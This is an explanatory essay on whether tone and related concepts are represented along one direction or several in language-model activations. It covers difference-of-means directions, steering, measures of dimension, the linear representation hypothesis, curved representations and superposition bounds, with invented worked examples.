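# Whether concepts such as tone have one dimension or several in language-model representations

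## What it means for tone to have a direction

A language model such as GPT or Llama turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Researchers have often found that a property of the text, such as whether a review is favourable, corresponds to position along a single line through that space. That line is the property's direction. Other researchers, especially since 2024, have found properties for which one line leaves out a good deal. Tone is an awkward but useful case because writers, readers and software developers don't all mean the same thing by the word.

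### From text to vectors

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, liken this vector, called the token's embedding, to a basic definition that ignores context. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from the vectors of earlier tokens, so if "mud" and "fish" appear before "bank", the vector for "bank" comes to represent a riverbank. The vector at a given layer is called the activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

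A sentence has one activation per token, but researchers usually want a single activation for the whole sentence. They either take the last token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to study how tone changes the representation of sentiment in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma model families.

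A single entry in the list rarely means much. Bau Lab's teaching page *Geometry of Distributed Representations* explains that the vectors for features (properties that the model represents) do not seem to line up with individual neurons, which are the entries of the list. Researchers are therefore interested in directions, which combine many entries. Beckmann and Queloz use furriness as an example. When an activation lies far along the furriness direction, the model represents the text as strongly involving something furry. They caution that position along a direction can track the degree of a graded property such as loudness, but for an entity or a yes-or-no property it is better read as how prominent the text makes that thing. Formality plainly comes in degrees, but sarcasm may not, so a high reading for sarcasm could mean that a remark is very sarcastic or only that it is unmistakably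 sarcastic.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only three numbers, and we gave the model four sentences, two about a changed restaurant booking and two about a cancelled train. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Sentence | Tone | Activation | Position along the formality direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We regret the late notice of Monday's revised booking time." | formal | (3, 2, 4) | 5.33 |
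| "Sorry, should've told you sooner about Monday's new time." | casual | (1, 0, 2) | 2.00 |
| "The operator regrets the cancellation of the 8.15 service." | formal | (2, 3, 3) | 4.33 |
| "Heads up, the 8.15's not running." | casual | (0, 3, 1) | 1.67 |

The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The casual booking sentence has a cosine of 0.91 with its formal version and only 0.28 with the casual train sentence, so topic affects the cosine much more than tone does.

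That is why researchers use contrast pairs, texts that differ in one property and are otherwise as alike as possible. One pair in Du and colleagues' dataset describes a restaurant's change of time formally as "inadequately communicated, resulting in unnecessary delays for the patrons" and casually as something that "ended up making us wait longer".

The difference-of-means method finds the formality direction by subtracting the average casual activation from the average formal one. The two formal activations average to (2.5, 2.5, 3.5) and the two casual ones to (0.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the difference is (2, 1, 2). Dividing this by its length, 3, gives the unit vector u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). For any activation a, the number a · u measures how far a lies along the direction, and the vector (a · u)u is its projection, the part of a that lies on the line. The last column of the table lists a · u for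 each sentence. Any cut-off between 2.00 and 4.33 sorts the four sentences correctly.

A cut-off on such a number is a crude probe. In practice, a probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns its weights from labelled activations. The direction it learns may not match the difference of means.

The same vector can also change the model's behaviour. Steering adds it to the activations while the model writes. Adding (2, 1, 2) to the casual booking sentence gives (3, 1, 4), which is close to the formal version, (3, 2, 4), but one too low in the middle entry. The casual train sentence moves to (2, 4, 3), which is one too high in the middle entry. Ablation subtracts each activation's projection onto u, so all four sentences score zero for formality. The two members of each pair still differ by a vector of length 0.94, down from 3.46 for the booking pair and 2.83 for the train pair.

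The dispute about tone is largely about that leftover. It might be noise, an effect of the subject matter, or a second component of formality that the averaging hid. Two pairs aren't enough to tell which, because their leftovers are always equal and opposite. With hundreds of pairs, a researcher can check whether the leftovers follow a pattern that also holds for new sentences. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, whatever the shape of the data, so finding a direction this way is not evidence that there is only one.

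Cosines and projections also depend on an often unstated choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors into one number. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, note that training constrains a model only through the probabilities it gives to the next word. Stretching or skewing the space of activations changes the angles between directions but leaves every prediction the same, provided the output-word vectors are changed to compensate. Park and colleagues propose a different rule, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the gender of the person it names, are at right angles. They estimate this rule from the covariance of the model's output-word vectors. Du and colleagues use the ordinary rule. An angle between two tone directions is therefore more informative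 when compared with other angles from the same model than on its own.

### Three things called dimension

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "dimension", which has three uses here. One is the width of the activation, meaning how many numbers it contains, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The model's design sets the width, which determines how much room there is, including room for a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other, but not how much of that room tone takes up.

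The intrinsic dimension of a concept is the number of values needed to specify where a text lies on it. People also count the dimensions of the concept's span, which is the smallest subspace that contains all of its representations. The two counts can differ. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the angle alone identifies the day, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But a circle doesn't fit on a line, so the span is a plane, which has two dimensions.

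Formality could behave the same way. If the path from slangy through neutral to stiff bends through the space, one number would still locate any sentence on the path, but a single straight direction would misplace some sentences. Two researchers with the same data could then disagree about whether formality is one-dimensional and both be right, because one is counting the numbers needed to locate a sentence on the path and the other is counting the straight directions needed to represent it.

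### What "tone" covers

In literary criticism, tone is the writer's attitude towards the subject and the audience, so it includes two attitudes. Guides for professional writers divide it further. UX Design Institute's *How to define your tone of voice in UX writing* lists four scales from the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group: funny to serious, formal to casual, respectful to irreverent, and enthusiastic to matter-of-fact. Describing a tone this way takes four numbers, though a model need not represent the four scales separately.

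In research on language models, "tone" can mean positive against negative, which most papers call sentiment, formal against casual, or a family of manners with no obvious order, such as warm, restrained, sarcastic and enthusiastic. The number of dimensions may well differ between these meanings. A contrast with two ends could in principle lie along one line. For a family, the choice of labels limits what anyone can find. The average activations of four groups, for example, span at most three dimensions once their common average is subtracted. Du and colleagues chose formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained. If restrained were simply the reverse of enthusiastic, and formal the reverse of casual, two directions would be enough to represent all four. If enthusiastic were also just a stronger form of casual, and restrained a stronger form of formal, one direction would be enough.

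People also agree more on some of these properties than on others. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, collected 15 kinds of style in four groups and had five annotators label each of 500 texts for all of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.81 for sentiment, 0.75 for politeness, 0.48 for formality and 0.38 for sarcasm. A direction computed from sarcasm labels reflects that disagreement, so a poor fit to one line may be due as much to the labels as to the model. Kang and Hovy also found that some styles tend to occur together in human writing, such as impoliteness and offensiveness. A direction computed from ordinary polite and rude texts will therefore pick up some offensiveness, which is another reason to prefer contrast pairs.

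### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that meanings have directions predates large language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which introduced the word2vec method of computing word vectors, reported that taking the vector for "King", subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "Queen". If the step from "Man" to "Woman" matches the step from "King" to "Queen", that shared step is a direction for gender.

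The evidence was weaker than the example suggests. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that the standard code excluded the three input words as possible answers. Without this restriction, accuracy on the usual test set fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the program returned the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king." *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) dropped the assumption that the steps for one relation are parallel, and assumed only that a flat boundary can separate the starting words from the target words. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured separately whether the steps for a relation share a direction and whether correct pairs such as France and Paris line up better than mismatched ones. They concluded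 that the analogy test was flawed but that several popular sets of word vectors still encode linguistic regularities.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why king − man + woman gives queen. It treats each word as a set of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The attributes' effects on the probabilities then multiply, so the logarithms add, with one term for each attribute. In word vectors built from those logarithms, each attribute contributes a fixed step, and the sum gives queen exactly. Korchinski and colleagues say the model extends easily to attributes with more than two values. The independence assumption is harder to meet for tone, given how much the styles Kang and Hovy studied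 vary together.

Researchers extended this idea to the activations of language models and called it the linear representation hypothesis. The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a recorded talk, calls it "widely believed folk wisdom" and soon turns from whether it is true to what it means. Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings: that the differences between paired words or texts fall on a common line, that a linear probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. They prove that the three are connected under their definitions, which cover concepts with two values, and find such representations for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that his team's earlier statement of the hypothesis had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that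 they add and scale linearly. He thought the second claim, which a feature with several dimensions can also satisfy, was much deeper.

### Where researchers differ

In practice, people often treat one direction as enough. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method, which averages the activations of texts in a target style such as joy and subtracts the average for contrasting styles. This gives each style one vector per layer, which is added at that layer while the model writes. The method relies on one vector being enough for each emotion, but not on all emotions lying along the same line.

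Du and colleagues argue that even sentiment needs more than one direction. They paired positive and negative texts about the same event in the same tone, subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive one's, and found a direction that all the tones share. Removing it left more than four-fifths of the length of a typical difference, and what remained varied systematically with tone. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) likewise represents an author's style as a set of directions, one for each aspect, but merges them into a single vector for steering.

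Counting straight directions may also be the wrong approach. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Their interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles in their computations. Tone is unlikely to be cyclical, but a graded concept could still lie on a curve or a surface.

Others would say that the number of dimensions depends on the task and the texts used. On the task, Olah notes that any fixed point on a curved feature defines its own ray from the origin, so a probe for one predetermined meaning needs only that ray. A hostility detector might then work with one direction even if hostility were a small region of a broad surface of tones. On the texts, Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single concept vector changes with the examples used and how the probe is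 trained.

Whether tone has one direction or several matters because monitors and steering methods often assume one. A monitor that measures only one direction cannot detect anything at right angles to it. If it learned to detect hostility from shouting and insults, it will miss an icily polite message whose hostility the model represents in a perpendicular direction. Steering along one direction can likewise miss part of a concept, even when the effect is striking. Beckmann and Queloz recount how Anthropic researchers forced one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, after which the model produced text claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output, but it doesn't show whether the direction captures everything the model represents about the bridge. Similarly, a direction that reliably makes a model write more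 formally may not capture everything the model represents about formality.

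## How to define and count a concept's dimensions

In his July 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah traced the confusion between one-dimensional features and linear ones to his team's original definition, which described an activation as a sum,

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where W₁ is one feature's direction and the single number x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. He proposed keeping the word "linear" for the way features scale and add, which leaves the counting of dimensions as a separate problem.

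### Rays on a surface

Olah's definition of linearity has two conditions. The first, "composition as addition", is that when a text has two features, its activation contains the sum of what each contributes. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that as a feature gets stronger, its contribution gets longer but keeps the same direction. He considered also requiring that a linear function be able to read off a feature's intensity with little noise, but he wasn't sure this belonged in the definition.

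Neither condition limits a feature to one number. Its possible contributions could form a curve or a surface, called a manifold if it is smooth. Scaling any point on it up or down traces a ray from the origin, and all the rays together form a cone. Moving along a ray changes the feature's strength, while moving to another ray changes its meaning.

A probe for one fixed meaning needs only that meaning's ray. If tones of politeness form a surface, a detector for curt politeness and a detector for effusive politeness will find different rays, and both may work well. Olah adds that no ray is privileged. There are infinitely many, so finding a good one doesn't show how many dimensions the surface has.

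For tone, it isn't obvious which changes count as changes in intensity. If a stiff letter has more formality than a correct one, their vectors lie on the same ray, and formality takes up one line. If "stiff" and "correct" are two values of a feature called register, moving from one to the other changes the vector's direction, and the scale is a curve. Both descriptions are reasonable English, so only measurement can show which one fits a model.

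### When two axes are two features

Anyone can bundle two unrelated features together and call the result two-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wanted a definition that would exclude such bundles. They treat a feature as a rule that assigns a list of numbers to each text on which it is active. One may rotate and shift the axes of that list, then split the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes meets either of these conditions:

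- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable and suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example.
- a and b are never active together, so that whenever one varies the other stays at zero. They call this a mixture and suggest breeds of dog.

A feature that no choice of axes can split in either way is irreducible, and only then does it count as truly multidimensional.

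Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two indices. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when they are independent. The minimum runs over all allowed rotations and splits. A low value means some choice of axes makes a and b nearly independent.

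The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

To compute the mixture index, one looks for a direction v and an offset c that put as many texts as possible in a thin band around zero. ε sets the band's width relative to the typical size of the values, which is the square root in the formula. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. A high mixture index means that some coordinate is inactive for much of the data. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and, despite its name, a high separability index.

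Suppose tone has two axes. A text scores +1 for formal or −1 for casual on the first, and +1 for warm or −1 for cool on the second. The table gives the indices for two invented collections of texts with different mixes of tone.

| Collection | Formal, warm | Formal, cool | Casual, warm | Casual, cool | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits | 0.5 |
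| Lopsided | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.28 bits | 0.8 |

In the even collection, you can't predict a text's warmth from its formality. Under this definition, tone is therefore two one-dimensional features, even though describing a text's tone takes two numbers. People who say that tone "has two dimensions" may be describing the same data as people who call it a pair of one-dimensional features.

The lopsided collection resembles ordinary correspondence, in which formal letters tend to be cool. No rotation makes its coordinates independent, but turning the axes by 45 degrees puts every text at zero on one of them. One new axis runs from formal and cool to casual and warm, and the other from formal and warm to casual and cool. Tone is reducible again, this time as a mixture, and its two features are blends of formality and warmth. The same rotation works for the even collection. We therefore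 can't use a dataset whose four tones sit at the corners of a square to show that tone is irreducible, however many texts it contains.

Using graded scores for formality and warmth doesn't necessarily make the pair irreducible. If the scores form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, some rotation always makes the coordinates independent, even when formality and warmth are strongly correlated. An irreducible pair needs a more unusual shape, such as a ring. In GPT-2, the groups of dictionary vectors for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 candidates on a combined score.

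The result also depends on the texts. A model might represent formality and warmth the same way in novels and complaints, yet the two qualities could be independent only in the novels. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and don't involve intervening in the model, so these indices wouldn't detect a model using two independent coordinates together in one computation.

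### The number of groups limits the answer

Most work on tone starts from labelled groups of texts, and the number of groups limits the result before anyone looks at a model. Let m₁, …, m_k be the average activations of k groups, and let m̄ be the average of those averages. Centring replaces each mᵢ with dᵢ = mᵢ − m̄. The centred averages add up to zero, so

d_k = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_{k−1})

The last one is always a combination of the others, which means that k groups span at most k − 1 dimensions. With two groups,

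d₁ = (m₁ − m₂)/2 and d₂ = −d₁

so both lie on one line. This is why a comparison of formal with casual texts returns exactly one direction, unless the two averages happen to coincide.

Adding groups raises the maximum number of dimensions their averages can span, but it can also make the count too high, because sampling error tends to make the averages span that maximum. If each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1 within every group, and each group has 100 texts, the estimated average will miss the true one by a distance of about √(4,096/100), or 6.4. The errors for different groups point in unrelated directions, so five levels of formality whose true averages lie on a straight line will appear to span four dimensions. Five groups with shuffled labels would also span four, so the count alone can't show how many dimensions formality has.

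A better check is to recompute the averages from new texts and see whether the extra dimensions reappear. Even if they do, a third dimension among four tones may only mean that the researcher chose four tones that differ in three ways. To test whether the averages for formality alone lie on a curve, a researcher needs at least three levels of formality, with everything else held as constant as possible.

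### Effective dimension

A count of dimensions treats a large spread and a tiny one alike. Effective dimension weights them. First find the principal axes, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these axes, then

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

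The result is n if n variances are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the others. The table compares this measure with the two counts from the previous section, for points spread evenly along each curve and for the two invented collections.

| Data | Intrinsic dimension | Dimensions of the span | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
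| Quarter of a circle | 1 | 2 | 1.09 |
| Half of a circle | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Full circle | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Even collection of tones | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Lopsided collection of tones | 2 | 2 | 1.47 |

Effective dimension measures how evenly variance is spread across directions, and it is a poor guide to shape. A scale could bend through a right angle and still have an effective dimension of only 1.09, so a value close to 1 doesn't rule out a curve. A full circle and two independent axes both have an effective dimension of 2.

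The effective dimension is also sensitive to scale. If formality and warmth were independent but formality had nine times the variance, the effective dimension would be 1.22, though there would still be two separate features. Noise has the opposite effect. If a concept varies along one direction with a variance of 100, adding noise with a variance of 0.1 along each of the other 4,095 directions raises the effective dimension from 1 to about 26. It is therefore safer to apply the formula to averages or to differences within contrast pairs than to raw activations, and to subtract an estimate of the noise.

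However, principal axes with little variance can still carry information. Olah points out that neighbouring points on a curved feature are nearly parallel, so a model may bend the curve through extra dimensions to distinguish them. Keeping only the first two principal axes for a tidy plot may discard the dimensions that separate similar meanings.

### Theories of straight directions

The choice of measure would matter less if we could predict from theory what shape a concept's representation should have. For concepts with two values, there are good arguments that models represent them as a direction.

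Park and colleagues start with pairs of output words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They define the concept as linearly represented if, for every such pair, the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of one common vector. They prove that this vector then works as a probe. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log odds between them are proportional to the dot product of this vector and the context's activation. The same holds for "roi" and "reine", though the constant of proportionality may change.

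To turn the probe into a steering vector, they need the inner product mentioned in the previous section. Its formula is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where γ is the vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance of its entries. The derivation assumes that if two concepts can vary freely, then knowing a random word's value for one says little about its value for the other. A French word, for instance, is no more likely than an English one to refer to a man. This assumption doesn't determine the inner product completely. It leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park and colleagues choose the simplest option.

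"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, mostly word forms and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences within word pairs lined up with a common direction far better than differences between random words. None of the 27 was a tone; the nearest was the contrast between common and less common synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". The paper's theory would apply to formality if pairs of formal and casual words gave parallel differences. But it defines a concept as a two-valued contrast with one direction, so a test based on it could show that formality lacks such a direction, but not that it has two.

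Unlike Engels and colleagues, Park and colleagues also treat concepts as independent if they can vary freely, however writers usually combine them. A letter can be formal and warm even if most formal letters are cool. Formality and warmth should therefore be at right angles under Park and colleagues' inner product, even though they aren't independent in the lopsided collection.

Why would training produce parallel differences at all? Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a derivation based on a simplified picture of language. Every concept is a yes-or-no variable. A context settles some of them and leaves others open, and the next word settles them all. If f is the context's vector and g₁ and g₀ are the vectors of two possible words, the model's log-odds between those words are

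log(p₁/p₀) = f · (g₁ − g₀)

If a context leaves gender open, and the model gives gender the same odds whatever the other concepts are, then the right-hand side must have the same value for "queen" and "king" as for "woman" and "man". Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the two differences has a zero product with f. This holds for every context that leaves gender open, so the two differences must match in all the directions those contexts span.

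Jiang and colleagues have a second argument, based on gradient descent, that doesn't require the strong assumption of equal odds. Gradient descent trains a model by adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The researchers consider only the part of the task that involves one concept, hold the context vectors fixed, and prove that training then turns all the word differences for that concept towards a single direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between such differences was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, they found real but much weaker alignment between directions computed from contexts and directions computed from words. They suggest that this is partly because abstract concepts needn't lie in a one-dimensional space.

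The theory treats positive versus negative sentiment as an example of a yes-or-no concept, so it assumes part of what studies of tone set out to discover about sentiment. It doesn't cover degrees. It could represent a five-level scale of formality only as four yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this text at least neutral?" Each question might get its own direction, and the proofs don't guarantee that the four directions would be the same. The main proofs also assume that every combination of answers can occur, but a text can't be very formal without being at least neutral.

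### Theories of curves

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) let a feature take any value in a space with a notion of distance, such as a line, a circle or a map. As in Olah's account, a feature contributes a direction multiplied by an intensity. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that values and directions match one to one, with no jumps. If it holds, the directions have the same topology as the values, so a scale with two ends becomes a curve with two ends, and a cycle becomes a loop. The hypothesis determines the intrinsic dimension of this curve or loop, but not how many dimensions it spans.

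Bending such a curve might be useful to a model. Much of what one layer passes to the next goes through linear functions, and a linear function of position on a straight line can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat, so it can't peak at neutral prose, in the middle of the formality scale. If z is the position on the scale, a response that peaks in the middle needs something like z − z², which a linear readout can produce only if z² has a direction of its own. More generally, Modell and colleagues construct a curve in p + 2 dimensions that makes every polynomial in z up to degree p available to linear readouts. The extra dimensions let later layers compute more from z, although z alone still locates each text on the curve.

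This theory applies to tone more readily than the two-valued theories do, because it allows degrees and doesn't require a straight line. But it can be hard to decide how far apart two values of a concept are. When Modell and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small represents the years of the twentieth century, the years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the gaps between recent years were larger. They got a good fit only after assuming a logarithmic scale that ended in 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. Such a guess is harder to make for tone, because there is no agreed distance between chatty and neutral, or between neutral and legalistic. Modell and colleagues name emotions as a case where even a starting hypothesis would be difficult.

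The statistics of text give a more specific prediction. The previous section described how Korchinski and colleagues derived straight steps from two-valued attributes that affect which words appear together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach to continuous attributes. Its main assumption, called translation symmetry, is that how often two words occur together, relative to what their individual frequencies would produce, depends only on the distance between them on some scale. For example, January and March should be related in the same way as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart.

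Word vectors of the word2vec type capture the strongest patterns in a table of these co-occurrences. When the entries depend only on distance, those patterns are waves, so each word's coordinates are sines and cosines of its position. The slowest wave has the largest variance. For a cyclic concept such as the months, the slowest pair of waves forms a circle. For a scale with two ends, the coordinates trace an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples.

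Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much a single direction might miss on such a scale. If positions run from −1 to 1 and the association between words fades as exp(−distance/σ), a wave with frequency k has variance 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). When σ is large, so that association fades slowly, the variances fall in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The best single direction then holds 6/π² of the total variance, or about 61%, and the effective dimension is 2.5. When σ is 1, that direction's share drops to about 45%.

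Even so, in the slow-fading case a word's position along this direction has a correlation of 0.99 with its true position on the scale. A linear probe could therefore recover the scale almost perfectly even though two-fifths of the variance lies outside this direction. The concept would count as one-dimensional if judged by the probe, but not if judged by the variance. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally, for cyclic scales and their higher-dimensional counterparts, that a linear probe recovers position more accurately as it uses more of the waves.

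The predicted curves for months and historical years match both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models. The months still formed a circle even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, because words such as "ski" and "beach" carry information about the season. Many words also carry information about register, so the same mechanism could plausibly work for formality.

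The symmetry is harder to believe here. A neutral word can appear alongside almost any other word, while slang and legal terms each appear mostly with words of their own kind, so the middle of the scale is unlike its ends. The theory also concerns the vectors of individual words, but the tone of a sentence depends on how its words combine. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain the effects of context. For instance, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, a language model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer.

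### Atomic features

A curve could also arise from many straight features acting together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took the linear representation hypothesis as a postulate and worked out what follows. They write a text's vector as

f(x) = A z(x)

The columns of A are directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. The strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero for any one text. The directions must also be distinct enough that the strengths can be recovered from the vector. If the texts cover the combinations of features thoroughly enough, the features are unique in a strong sense. Any smaller set of directions that also describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some texts. Peng and colleagues therefore call the features atomic.

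Peng and colleagues tested the theory with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the most common features found by smaller ones and add rarer ones. About 70% of the entries in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their entries, whereas principal axes computed from the same collections shared at most 15%. This supports the idea that the dictionaries reflect something stable in the representation. However, the paper studied the outputs of two text-embedding models and left the activations inside language models to future work.

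They argue that curves are compatible with atoms, because features with unrelated directions can still trace a curve if their strengths are correlated. On a formality scale, a slang feature might fade as a plain-prose feature rises, and plain prose might then give way to a legalistic feature. The path would curve even though each feature is a straight direction. Engels and colleagues would ask whether that path is an irreducible feature in its own right. Olah suggests that continuity might help to decide, since a single continuous feature is the more natural description if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. For tone, the equivalent would be prose that falls between two recognisable registers.

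In the atomic theory, strengths can't be negative, so one atom can't run from casual through zero to formal. Two atoms can't point in exactly opposite directions either, because equal amounts of them would cancel out and couldn't be recovered. If formal and casual are separate atoms and neutral prose has neither, the scale bends at neutral and takes up two dimensions. It stays straight if casual is simply the absence of formal, or if one atom gains exactly as much as the other loses. Comparing only formal and casual texts gives a single direction in every case. To tell whether the scale bends, a researcher would need to include neutral texts and check whether their average lies on the line between the formal and casual averages.

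## How sharply a large model can separate directions

To check whether neutral prose lies on the line between formal and casual, a researcher has to compare directions, and such comparisons are easy to misread in a space with thousands of dimensions. "Sharp" can mean three things. Two directions are well separated if they are close to perpendicular. A direction is clean to read if a text's other features hardly affect what a probe measures along it. Researchers have estimated a direction well if a new batch of texts would give them almost the same one. A wider model should have an advantage in separation and clean reading, but width doesn't directly help with estimation.

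### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

The cosine between two random unit vectors with d entries each averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the axes are rotated so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.016, so two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

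A space therefore has room for far more directions than dimensions if small overlaps don't matter. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard inequality to work out how many. The chance that two random directions have a cosine further than ε from zero is at most

2·exp(−dε²/2)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.6 in a billion. A set of m directions contains about m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most m²·exp(−dε²/2). This bound stays below 1 until m reaches about 28,000. When the expected number is below 1, some sets must have no pairs over the limit, so about 28,000 directions can fit with every pairwise cosine under 0.1. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-2 Small's width of 768 and for 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model.

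| Width | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Directions sure to fit with all cosines below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 7 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 28,000 |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 22 trillion |

The bound is conservative. It guarantees only seven directions at a width of 768, even though that width has room for 768 exactly perpendicular ones. A more exact calculation for random directions gives over 100,000 at a width of 4,096. Still, the bound grows exponentially with width, which makes superposition plausible. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

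But a trained model's directions aren't random, and those for related concepts are similar. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write about two million short stories in matched pairs, covering 1,036 contrasts such as warmth against coldness. They computed a direction for each contrast as a difference of means. In Qwen3-8B (width 4,096), the warmth direction had a cosine of 0.94 with the direction for empathy against indifference and 0.85 with the one for care against harm. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 directions was 0.16, ten times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions.

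Scherbakov and colleagues also applied the effective-dimension formula to all 1,036 directions and got 10.3. The typical cosine between two of the directions, ignoring sign, is therefore 1/√10.3, or about 0.31. This is about as crowded as random directions would be in a space of ten dimensions. Some of the crowding comes from the choice of concepts, which were selected for their relevance to AI safety. Many of the contrasts set something good against something bad, and the largest shared component runs from pairs such as exploitation to pairs such as earning trust. Still, warmth and coldness are much closer to what people mean by tone than a random vector is, and the directions in this set leave most of the available space unused.

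### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often run together. One is that a model stores features linearly, by adding up a vector for each. The other is that a linear probe can read them back. If feature j has strength zⱼ and representation vector aⱼ, then a probe bᵢ for feature i gives

bᵢ · (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

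The last sum is the interference. Suppose each probe equals its feature's direction, strengths run from −1 to 1, and all 28,000 directions have pairwise cosines below 0.1. If at most five features are active in any one text, the interference stays below 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 distinguishes a feature at full strength from an absent one for all 28,000 features.

To allow ten active features with the same guarantee, the cosines must stay below 0.05. The bound depends on dε², so halving ε means quadrupling the width to 16,384. Garg and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the width must grow as the square of the number of active features, whatever representation and probe vectors the model uses. Using a cut-off to get only a yes-or-no answer from the probe reduces the required width, but not by much. The width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of active features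 if they are read non-linearly, by finding the feature strengths with the smallest total that would produce the activation. For both linear and non-linear reading, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of stored features.

A model could therefore hold more information about a text's tone than any linear probe can recover. A later layer could extract the remaining information only by a non-linear computation.

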